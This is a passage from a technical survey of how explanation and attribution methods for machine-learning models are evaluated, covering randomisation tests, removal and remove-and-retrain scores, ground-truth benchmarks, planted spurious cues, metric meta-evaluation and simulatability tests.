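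Some resemblance between the heatmaps from before and after scrambling is also correct, because scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers unchanged. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot either, so an accurate heatmap leaves the lake blank both times. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues proved that if a single unit receives equally many strong and weak inputs, and every strong input is at least ten times as large as every weak one, random weights have at most about a 3% chance of giving the weak group as large a positive effect as the strong group.

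Some networks also contain skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled individual layers of ResNet-34, which has such connections, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet categories still correlated with the original ones. "Necessary" therefore needs qualifying, because an explanation has to change only as much as the model's behaviour does.

The same group compared the randomisation test with a removal test on three networks and 1,000 photographs. They replaced the 30 highest-ranked patches of each photograph with blurred copies and recorded how far the output fell. Guided Backprop, which had failed the randomisation test, clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network and divides it among each unit's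 inputs. The two tests' results may be compatible, because edges matter to almost any image classifier. A heatmap that mostly traces edges can therefore pick out influential patches while revealing little about the particular network.

Binder and colleagues conclude that a randomisation test can show whether the weights affect an explanation at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass. They also collect earlier objections. Sundararajan and Taly showed that Integrated Gradients passes when the comparison keeps the signs of the attributions, which agrees with Adebayo and colleagues' own signed correlations. Yona and Greenfeld found that some methods seem to fail because of the task chosen for the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reran the test on image and text models and found that every method that leaves the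 gradients unmodified during backpropagation was sensitive to the weights.

Binder and colleagues suggest two ways to fix the test. One is to measure change only in the parts of the input that the unscrambled layers respond to, and the other is to exclude whatever passes through skip connections. They admit that both are hard to define in general or need tailoring to each kind of network, which would remove the test's main attraction.

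A simpler improvement is to add controls. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph-based models of the Earth system, scrambles the model's weights with five different random seeds and compares the resulting heatmaps with those from the trained model. It also compares the trained model's heatmaps with the input, to detect a method that merely reproduces the input. Comparing the random models' heatmaps with each other and with the input indicates how much similarity to expect when a model has learned nothing.

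The opposite test changes the model in a way that should make no difference. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a version by Kindermans and others, in which testers shift the input and adjust the model to cancel the shift, so any change in the explanation is a fault. Suppose a model multiplies a debt feature by 60, with "yes" coded as 1 and "no" as 0. If testers recode the answers as 2 and 1 and have the model subtract 1 before multiplying, every applicant keeps the same score and the gradient is still 60. But for applicants who answered "yes", gradient times input doubles from 60 to 120.

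### Removing what the explanation ranks highest

Removal tests compare an explanation with the model's own outputs. Let *s*(*x*) be the model's score for the output in question and *R* the set of features that an explanation picks out. Write $x^{R}$ for the input with only those features kept and $x^{\setminus R}$ for the input with only those features removed. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the two simplest scores as

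$$\text{sufficiency gap}=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}).$$

An explanation does well if the model's score barely changes when the input contains only the chosen features (a low sufficiency gap) and falls a lot when those features are removed (high comprehensiveness).

The applicant in the original loan example scores 80. Having high debt (D), a missed payment (M) or both adds 60 points in total, and short job tenure (T) adds 20. As before, removing a feature means setting it to "no".

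| Explanation | Score with only these features | Sufficiency gap | Score without them | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {D} | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| {T} | 20 | 60 | 60 | 20 |

{D} does better on the sufficiency gap because debt alone produces most of the score, though the model does not need it when there is also a missed payment. {T} does better on comprehensiveness because no other feature can replace job tenure, though it produces little of the score alone. The two measures still conflict when an explanation has two features. {D, T} has a perfect sufficiency gap of 0 but a comprehensiveness of only 20, while {D, M} has a gap of 20 and a comprehensiveness of 60.

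Both scores depend on how many features the explanation includes. Deletion and insertion curves avoid a fixed cut-off by following the whole ranking. Let $S_k$ be the *k* highest-ranked features and *d* the number of features. Averaged over every step, the two scores are

$$\text{deletion}=\frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\bigl[s(x)-s(x^{\setminus S_k})\bigr],\qquad \text{insertion}=\frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{k=0}^{d}s(x^{S_k}).$$

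Testers can remove features in order of ranked importance and measure the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), often stopping after a set number of steps. They can also restore features in the same order and measure the area under the resulting curve. Higher values are better for both measures, because a good ranking makes the model's score fall early when features are removed and recover early when they are restored.

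| Ranking | Scores during deletion | Deletion | Scores during insertion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D, M, T | 80, 80, 20, 0 | 35 | 0, 60, 60, 80 | 50 |
| D, T, M | 80, 80, 60, 0 | 25 | 0, 60, 80, 80 | 55 |
| T, D, M | 80, 60, 60, 0 | 30 | 0, 20, 80, 80 | 45 |

The ranking D, T, M is the best for insertion and the worst for deletion. A ranking scores better on deletion if it lists both causes of the 60 points early, but better on insertion if it lists one of them and then job tenure.

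Infidelity tests the attribution numbers themselves. The tester draws changes *I* from some distribution, subtracts each one from the input, and compares the observed change in the score with the change that the attributions *φ* predict:

$$\text{infidelity}=\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^{\top}I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

A lower infidelity is better. Suppose each change removes one loan feature, chosen at random. The model's score drops by 0, 0 or 20, depending on the feature, so the one-at-a-time attribution (0, 0, 20) has an infidelity of 0 and the Shapley values (30, 30, 20) have an infidelity of 600. If every change instead removes all three features together, the score drops by 80. The Shapley values predict this exactly, but the one-at-a-time attribution predicts a drop of 20, so its infidelity is 3,600. Each attribution has the lower infidelity when the test repeats the calculation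 that produced it.

### Inputs the model has never seen

Setting a field in a loan application to "no" gives a form that a real applicant might submit, but a photograph with grey squares or a sentence with half its words missing may be out-of-distribution, or unlike anything in the training data. If the model's output then changes, the missing part may have mattered, or the model may be behaving erratically because the input is unfamiliar. The score alone does not distinguish between these causes.

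Testers have tried various replacements for the removed pixels. Shanklin and colleagues describe a deletion test that fills 9×9 squares of an image with random pixel values, and an insertion test that starts from a blurred copy and restores pixels. Binder and colleagues used blurred patches because blurring removes texture but keeps the colours, so the altered image is less of an outlier. They acknowledge that the image is still partly implausible and that another replacement would give different measurements. The baseline problem therefore also affects the tests used to judge explanations.

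In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50, a common image classifier, on ImageNet photographs. It labelled 76.68% of the test photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with an average colour. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53% accuracy, so the remaining tenth of the pixels still held most of the information needed to recognise the object. Most of the first network's drop in accuracy therefore seems to come from its unfamiliarity with such pictures.

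The same effect can make a bad explanation look good. Hooker and colleagues created a dataset with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed these, so the ranking appeared to identify important features. With retraining, accuracy held until all 12 were gone.

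### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues turned this into a benchmark called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It has four steps:

1. Compute an explanation for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with an average colour, and do the same for 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. Train new models from scratch on each altered dataset.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The faster accuracy falls as more pixels disappear, the better the explanation method.

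The researchers applied the test to 18 variants of heatmap methods on three collections of photographs, training five networks for each setting. For comparison, they included a random ranking of the pixels and an edge filter, neither of which uses the model.

The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than the random ranking or the edge filter, and often did worse. SmoothGrad, run with 15 noisy copies of each image, also failed to beat the random ranking. Two variants, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance. Squaring alone helped only slightly, and Hooker and colleagues could not explain why squaring and averaging together worked so well.

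The plain gradient thus passes the randomisation tests but does no better than chance at finding pixels whose removal lowers a retrained network's accuracy. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also reports mixed results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. With Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop and DeepSHAP, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels had been removed. Other methods, including GradCAM, did find pixels that affected accuracy.

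However, retraining means that the network being tested is not the one the heatmaps explained. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a sharp fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the original network used the removed pixels. *GANMEX* (2020) distinguishes more firmly between AOPC, which measures a particular model, and ROAR, which is more of an indicator of which features are important in the dataset.

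The second loan model shows how much the two can differ. It ignores missed payments and adds 60 points for high debt, but 90% of applicants with a missed payment also have high debt. If a tester deletes the debt column and retrains, the new model can use missed payments to guess the debt correctly for nine applicants in ten. Its accuracy barely falls, so ROAR makes debt look unimportant, although debt had the largest effect in the original model. Accuracy may not fall until the tester has removed every feature that carries the same information, so Hooker and colleagues recommend measuring it at several levels of removal.

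A later objection concerns the shape of the removed area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, tried two rankings that contain no information about any model. One removed scattered random pixels and the other removed a single random rectangle. On a dataset of bird photographs, retrained networks had the following accuracy:

| Share of the image removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
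|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

The rectangle scores much better on ROAR than the scattered pixels, although neither explains anything. This is because a rectangle may hide the whole bird, while a network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels.

Song and colleagues then blurred real heatmaps. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality, it cannot add information about the model. Yet blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, which covered three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. It also improved the average result in 78 of 81 comparisons using ROAD, a variant that another group had designed partly to stop the shape of the removed area from revealing the label. Among maps that the testers had not blurred, smoothness accounted for between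 82% and 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the level of removal.

They also constructed an extreme case with two pixels, in which the label is the value of the first. The original heatmap correctly highlights whichever pixel the model relies on, while a processed version always highlights the first. The processed version contains no information about the model, but it gets a better ROAR score because removing the first pixel always removes the information that determines the label.

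The blurring experiment is less conclusive than the rectangle experiment. Blurring cannot add information, but it can suppress noise and make the existing information easier to use, so a better score may be partly deserved. A better score from rectangles can't be justified this way. The rectangle results also cast some doubt on the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels. It is unclear how much of their advantage comes from the shape of the removed areas. Song and colleagues don't advise abandoning ROAR, but they want testers to report heatmap smoothness alongside the score.

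### Models trained to handle missing input

Another way to avoid strange inputs is to train the model to handle inputs with gaps. *F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) before running the removal test. According to its experiments on several kinds of data, this greatly reduces the out-of-distribution problem and assesses explanations more accurately than earlier removal scores. Fine-tuning starts from the original model and needs much less training than ROAR, so the tested model is presumably closer to the original. It is still a different model, so a tester would need to check that it behaves the same way on complete inputs.

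A developer can remove even that difference by training the model on text with masked words from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs. Its training replaces a random share of the words in each text, from none to all, with a special mask, and the model learns to restore them. A masked position is therefore a normal input that means "no information here". A tester can mask a word to measure its importance while using the model as it was trained, and doesn't need a second model.

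The loss in performance seems moderate. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size whose developers used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison covers the whole design, which also routes the model's predictions through concepts that people can name, so it doesn't isolate the effect of masking.

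Testers still have to choose a baseline even when the model was trained on text with masked words. A model that has learned to restore masked words can often infer a missing word from the ones around it, so removing the word measures how much it adds to the rest of the text. This is close to the conditional baseline in the loan example. If a sentence contains two words with the same meaning, masking either one may change the output little, and sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree as they did about debt and missed payments.

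### Choosing a score

Shanklin and colleagues offer an account of why removal scores conflict. They show that eight of them fit one formula. For an explanation *e* of the output at *x*,

$$\text{Faith}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu_{x,e}}\bigl[\ell_{x,e}(\omega;s)\bigr].$$

The distribution *ν* determines which altered inputs the tester compares with the original. The rule *ℓ* turns the model's scores for the two inputs into a measure of agreement with the explanation. The operation $\mathcal{A}$, usually an average, combines these measures into one number.

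| Score | Altered inputs | What counts as agreement | How results combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Chosen features removed | The score falls | Single comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only the chosen features kept | The score stays high | Single comparison |
| Deletion (AOPC) | Top features removed step by step | The score falls | Average |
| Insertion | Top features restored step by step | The score is high | Average |
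| Infidelity | Changes drawn from a chosen distribution | The attributions predict the change in score | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of a fixed size replaced by a baseline | Larger total attributions go with larger drops | Correlation |

The other two scores add random noise to some of the features. In one, the output should change when the noise affects the highest-ranked features, and in the other, it should stay the same when the noise affects the rest. Deletion and comprehensiveness use the same rule for agreement and differ only in the inputs they compare.

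Faithfulness correlation can rank the same two explanations of the same model in opposite orders, depending on how many features the tester removes at a time. In the original loan model, removing one feature at a time gives drops of 0, 0 and 20 for D, M and T. The Shapley values of 30, 30 and 20 have a correlation of −1 with these drops, the worst possible result, while the one-at-a-time attribution has a correlation of +1. Removing two features at a time gives a drop of 60 for D and M together and 20 for either of the other pairs. The Shapley values for these pairs add up to 60, 50 and 50, which gives a correlation of +1, while the one-at-a-time attribution adds up to 0, 20 and 20, which gives −1.

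Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same attributions in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features that gives the input a score of 20. Of three attributions, the first has an infidelity of 0 but the worst sufficiency gap (19) and the lowest comprehensiveness (14). The second has the best sufficiency gap (13), and the third has the highest comprehensiveness (19). Adding a feature never lowers the model's score, so the conflict doesn't depend on features that work against each other.

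Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for such conflicts: people may mean different things by faithfulness, they may measure the same quantity with different errors, or they may share a general idea but fill in its details differently. Shanklin and colleagues favour the third, arguing that all eight scores share a general idea because they all judge an explanation by the model's outputs. The formula also reproduces each score's ranking exactly, so the differences lie in the quantities themselves, not in measurement errors.

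The first half of that argument follows partly from which scores they admitted. Their conditions allow only scores that compare the model's output for the original input with its output for altered ones, which excludes ROAR because it changes the model. Someone who thinks a faithful explanation must follow the model's internal computation would reject all of these scores, and the formula gives no reason to abandon that view. The argument is persuasive for people who accept tests based on outputs. "The reason is D" can mean that debt is enough to produce a high score or that the score would fall without it, and a general requirement of accuracy doesn't settle which meaning to use.

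The choice of score therefore has to be justified by how the explanation will be used. Shanklin and colleagues look for that justification in what the explanation is about, the rules that govern it and the purpose of disclosing it. A developer who wants to know whether high debt alone can trigger a refusal should measure sufficiency. For an applicant who is thinking of paying off the debt, comprehensiveness is the relevant score, and its value of 0 for {D} is a useful warning. But the explanation's use may not justify every choice. In their case study of the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants, Shanklin and colleagues find good reasons to choose a baseline close to the standard for approval, but no decisive reason to prefer one way of ranking features that affect the score jointly.

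## Benchmarks with a known right answer

Testers can build the model or the data themselves, so that they know the right explanation, or ground truth, before they run any method. They then measure how far each method's output is from it. A removal test cannot establish which explanation is right, because it compares an explanation with the model's response to altered inputs. Knowing the ground truth also removes an ambiguity that Dembinsky and colleagues describe, in which a person sees a heatmap highlight something odd and cannot tell whether the method or the model is at fault.

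Even when testers know the model's formula, more than one attribution can be correct, as the loan example showed with two. Testers who write down a ground truth have to make the same kinds of choice that Sarpong and Commey find in attribution methods, such as which baseline to use, and they may favour methods that make the same choices.

### Models built by hand

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, borrowed an idea from software engineering, where a unit test checks one small piece of a program. They set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network shows a single behaviour:

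- **Weighted sum:** the model multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
- **Conflict:** one feature cancels another. For example, a normal temperature stops being reassuring if the patient has taken a drug against fever.
- **Interaction:** a yes-or-no feature changes the weight of another feature, as when salary counts for more in older applicants.
- **Meaningful zero:** a value of zero carries information, like a heart rate of zero.
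- **AND and OR:** the model computes a logical rule.

They ran seven methods on 1,000 cases per test and repeated each experiment five times. The table gives the mean squared difference from the ground truth, so lower is better. DeepLIFT compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity on a baseline input. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from random orderings of the features.

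| Test | Gradient times input | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | KernelSHAP | Shapley sampling | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.470 | 0.055 | 0.179 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | 0.128 | 0.073 | 0.099 |
| Meaningful zero | 11.899 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 0.094 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.010 | 0.064 |
| OR | 3.287 | 0 | 0.352 | 0.010 | 0.064 |

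In the conflict test, the cancelled signal leaves part of the network at a point where its slope is zero, so the gradient-based methods assign both features zero. Suppose the first feature would add 60 points and the second cancels them. Lee and colleagues define the ground truth by adding the first feature before the second, which gives 60 and −60. Exact Shapley values average over both orders, which gives 30 and −30. So even with no mistake in the calculation, their squared error is a quarter of that of a method that gives two zeros. Shapley sampling's error was about a third of the gradient-based methods', so the definition of the ground truth probably accounts for most of it.

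The interaction test has the same problem. Suppose salary adds 20 points for a young applicant and 60 for an older one. For an older applicant, the ground truth attributes all 60 points to salary and none to age, while the Shapley values are 40 for salary and 20 for age.

The meaningful-zero test is meant to check whether methods give credit to a feature whose value is zero, but it does not seem to measure this. Its ground truth comes from setting each feature to zero, which changes nothing if the feature is already zero. Integrated Gradients got a perfect score even though it always gives such a feature no credit.

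The gap between KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling is more informative, because both estimate the same quantity. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to KernelSHAP's reliance on a linear approximation. However, that approximation reproduces the Shapley values exactly if fitted to every combination of features, so the more likely cause is that KernelSHAP ran on too few combinations. The result is a reason to take care when running KernelSHAP, and it doesn't count against Shapley values.

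Another test exposed a fault in Captum, a widely used software library. Some features in the test's model raise the score of every class equally, so they cannot affect the predicted probabilities and should get no attribution. DeepLIFT had an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, which applied a normalisation step to the probabilities, although DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended applying it to the raw class scores. Following the original recommendation reduced the error to 0. Without a ground truth, testers could easily have blamed DeepLIFT itself.

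### An image benchmark and a tabular one

Good image classifiers can't be written by hand, so *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) trained networks on 50,000 computer-drawn birds and measured the ground truth afterwards. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The software can redraw a picture without the beak, so removing a part leaves no grey patch. The researchers also removed random parts from half of the training images, so the networks had already seen birds with missing parts.

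The benchmark uses the fall in the network's score when a part is removed as that part's true importance. A method's correctness is the rank correlation between these falls and the importance it assigns to the five parts, rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no correlation. The columns below show three common kinds of network. RISE is a method that hides random areas of the picture and records how the output changes.

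| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| GradCAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

None of the 24 combinations of method and network scored above 0.79, and the best method differed from network to network. Methods were much better at finding which parts mattered at all, with Integrated Gradients scoring 0.95 out of 1 on VGG16. Hesse and colleagues conclude that either the methods cannot reliably convey relative importance or a single number per part is too simple to describe the network. Another possible cause of the lower scores is that the ground truth comes from removing one part at a time, which undercounts parts that can substitute for each other, like debt and missed payments in the loan example.

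The benchmark can also test explanations other than heatmaps. ProtoPNet is a network that justifies its answer by matching patches of the picture to patches of training images. The two patches shared a bird part in only 510 of 1,000 matches, and about a quarter of the patches from the test pictures contained no part of the bird.

In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) generated tabular data from formulas with 20 features, of which only five or six mattered, and trained a network on each dataset. In the linear task, the score for each class is a weighted sum of five features, while in the interaction task the scores contain products of features. The correct attribution for each feature in a given case is its value times the formula's slope with respect to that feature. Katakam compared four established methods with a new one, AGOP-IxG, which resembles gradient times input but first filters out directions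 in which the model's output rarely varies.

| Method | Rank correlation, linear | Rank correlation, interaction | Share given to irrelevant features, linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.53 | 7% |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.23 | 17% |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.47 | 16% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.43 | 25% |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.43 | 30% |

These correlations understate how well the methods rank the features. In the linear task, the 15 irrelevant features tie at zero in the ground truth, but a method will usually give each a slightly different value. This limits its correlation to about 0.76, even if it ranks the five relevant features perfectly. In the interaction task, each class depends on only three or four features, and the limit is between 0.62 and 0.70. The lower limit is not enough to explain LIME's fall from 0.70 to 0.23. LIME uses a linear approximation, which can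 be expected to fit products of features poorly.

### When the model takes another route

The main objection to such benchmarks is that a trained model may reach the right output in a way its designers did not intend. An explanation method could then describe the model accurately and still score badly. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) warn in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* that even the labels in toy datasets may not reflect how the model decides.

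Katakam's results suggest that the network used features that the formula ignores. Gradient times input is calculated in nearly the same way as the ground truth, but with the trained network's slopes instead of the formula's. The two would have almost matched if the network had learned the formula, but the method gave 30% of its total to features that the formula ignores, so the network's output must respond to them. On the two harder tasks, the networks also fitted every training label, including those that random noise had changed, which probably required memorising. AGOP-IxG's filter may therefore make it a better guide to the formula than to the network. Katakam leaves out wrongly classified cases in case the network used other features there, but the network may have done so in correctly classified cases too.

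Image masks raise the same difficulty. In another part of XAI-Units, Lee and colleagues pasted shapes and dinosaurs onto textured backgrounds that gave no clue to the right answer. Three methods placed about 95% of their attribution on the object for a convolutional network, but about 70% for a vision transformer. The transformer may have used the background, in which case the lower figure is correct.

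Building the model by hand answers the objection completely but makes the test less realistic. The other reply is to measure the ground truth on the trained model, as Hesse and colleagues did with their birds. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) extended that approach to silhouettes, tables, and time series made by tracing each bird's outline. The time-series classifier was mediocre, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.63. This does not undermine the test, because the ground truth describes what the model does, including its mistakes.

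When the ground truth is measured from the model itself, the scores depend on which change is measured. In the tabular test, each feature has 101 possible levels, and the ground truth is the change in output when a feature drops by one level. This is very nearly a slope, which is what the plain gradient computes, so the gradient was almost bound to do well. It scored 0.98 for similarity to the ground truth, where 1 is perfect, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.64 and KernelSHAP 0.60. The ranking might change if the ground truth were instead the effect of removing a feature altogether.

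A method that succeeds on a toy model may also fail on a large one. Hesse and colleagues found that using real backgrounds and textured parts hardly affected their analysis, and they argue that the benchmark is useful as long as methods struggle to explain even simple models. Failures are therefore more informative than successes, though they do not always carry over either. In the conflict test of XAI-Units, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.175 on the hand-built model and only 0.060 on a trained one. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the conflict over many units, so that fewer of them have a slope of zero. Katakam's ranking did not hold on real data. In a remove-and-retrain test on census records, AGOP-IxG came last of the five methods, although the differences were tiny.

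### Planted shortcuts

Testers need to know much less about a model if they only check whether an explanation reveals one particular fault. They can plant a spurious cue in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether explanations reveal it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They pasted a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray of a child before puberty. Other cues were a pair of stripes and a blurred background.

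They tested whether the network had learned the cue by adding it to images that the network had put in other classes and counting how many switched to the class associated with the cue. A network counted as reliant on the cue if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue.

A tester who knows about the tag would naturally explain images that contain it. Adebayo and colleagues used the structural similarity index to compare each heatmap from the network that relies on the tag with an ideal one that highlights only the tag. They made the same comparison for the normal network, whose heatmaps should not highlight the tag.

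| Method | Hands, reliant | Hands, normal | Dogs, reliant | Dogs, normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. On the dog photographs, the gradient matched the tag slightly better for the network that ignored it. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to a tester who knew about it.

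A tester who does not know about the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the two networks' heatmaps for such images. If the heatmaps are similar, the tester cannot tell from them that one network is faulty. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with Guided Backprop but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other methods, a weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb. The heatmaps from those other methods did differ, but a tester with only one network could not make this comparison.

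The stronger evidence about unknown cues comes from their experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them were told about possible spurious cues. The median ratings for the faulty classifier were:

| What participants saw | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
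|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how strongly an output depends on a user-defined concept, such as "hospital tag". Only participants who knew about the cues and saw TCAV scores rejected the faulty classifier. The other explanations made people more cautious, but a median of 3 does not amount to rejection. Users must suspect a cue before they can define it as a concept, so TCAV is better for confirming a suspected cue than for discovering a new one. The need to suspect a cue first may also explain why students did so well in the husky experiment of Ribeiro and colleagues, where the snow was visible in the pictures that LIME explained.

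*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown cues. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on that task. A later part of this report covers tests in which hidden behaviours were planted in language models.

### From many scores to one ranking

Software toolkits let research groups run the same tests in the same way. Lee and colleagues describe Quantus as a Python package with more than 30 metrics that users apply to their own data and models. OpenXAI also supplies trained models, real datasets and a generator of synthetic data. Lee and colleagues object that its ground truth is guaranteed only for the most accurate possible model, which training may not produce. The toolkits make results easier to reproduce, but users still have to choose the metrics.

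*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) introduces LATEC, a benchmark that shows how much depends on that choice. It applies 17 methods and 20 metrics to images, 3D scans and point clouds. The metrics use different scales, so the researchers take the median score for each pairing of dataset and model, average these medians, and rank the methods on each metric. They then report each method's average rank and the spread of its ranks.

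A method's rank can vary widely between metrics. On images, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation designed for transformers came first on three faithfulness metrics and 16th or 17th on three others. For four methods, including DeepLIFT and gradient times input, the metrics for a given quality agreed significantly better than random rankings in only about 27% of cases. Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, did best overall, but even it placed anywhere from 1st to 11th on the image faithfulness metrics. Klein and colleagues also found no substantial gain in faithfulness from SmoothGrad or VarGrad, contrary to the remove-and-retrain results of Hooker and colleagues.

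Rankings of explanation methods usually held across datasets and models within one type of data, but changed considerably between types. LIME and KernelSHAP, for example, did much better on point clouds than on images. A leaderboard for photographs is therefore a poor guide to which method to use on medical scans.

A metric's settings can matter as much as the choice of metric. In the loan example, removing two features at a time instead of one reversed the ranking on faithfulness correlation. Klein and colleagues checked that their top five methods kept their places when the methods' settings changed, but this doesn't test the effect of the metrics' settings. Hedström and colleagues cite several studies that found metric settings difficult to choose.

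Combining scores can also create or exaggerate differences between methods. FunnyBirds averages three qualities into one score, and LIME gets about 0.3 although it does well at finding important parts. The benchmark treats LIME's output as a map of important and unimportant pixels with no degrees in between, so two of the three qualities are undefined and count as zero. Ranks also don't show how large a gap is. In Katakam's tests on real data, typical values were about 0.4 and the best and worst of the five methods differed by less than 0.01, but a leaderboard would still rank them first and fifth.

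### Testing the metrics

If metrics disagree, some of them may be bad measurements, so researchers have begun to test the metrics too. Hedström and colleagues call this meta-evaluation. In their opening example, the plain gradient is either the most or the least faithful of three methods, depending on the metric. They argue that without a ground truth, nobody can verify that a metric measures faithfulness, but researchers can still check whether it behaves consistently.

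The MetaQuantus framework tests explanation metrics for two kinds of failure. First, testers change the input or the model so slightly that the prediction stays the same, and a good metric should give nearly the same result as before. Second, they make a disruptive change, such as randomising the input or the model, and a good metric's result should change clearly. The framework controls the size of each change by its effect on the prediction, which testers can observe directly, rather than by its effect on the explanation.

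MetaQuantus can rule out erratic metrics, but a metric can pass both checks and still measure something other than faithfulness. For example, a metric that rewarded smooth heatmaps might change little under slight noise and a lot when randomisation made the heatmap rough. Smoothness is not evidence of faithfulness, as Song and colleagues' rectangles showed.

Results so far are discouraging. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite four meta-evaluations, two of them led by Miró-Nicolau, and report that all four found many widely used metrics to be unreliable and unstable from one experiment to the next. They blame the lack of an external reference, which benchmarks with a ground truth provide. But their own benchmark still needs a metric to compare an explanation with the ground truth, and the choice of metric can change how methods rank. On silhouettes, LIME scored lowest of six methods for similarity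 to the ground truth and highest for telling relevant areas from irrelevant ones.

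## Prediction tests: can a reader of the explanation foresee the model's output?

In a simulatability test, a reader studies some explanations and then predicts the model's outputs on new inputs. This reader, called the simulator, may be a person or a language model. The testers run the model and count how many predictions match its outputs, which they can do without knowing the right explanation.

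### How the test works

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, set out a procedure that later studies have followed:

1. Participants study 16 inputs with the correct labels and the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They go back to the first 16 inputs, this time with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new inputs again.

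The result is the difference between the two rounds:

$$\text{simulatability gain}=\text{accuracy}_{\text{with explanations}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{without}}.$$

Hase and Bansal credit any gain in prediction accuracy to the explanations, but their participants also read the examples twice, so practice may account for some of it. In a stricter version, one group sees the explanations, another rereads the examples without them, and researchers compare how much each group improves.

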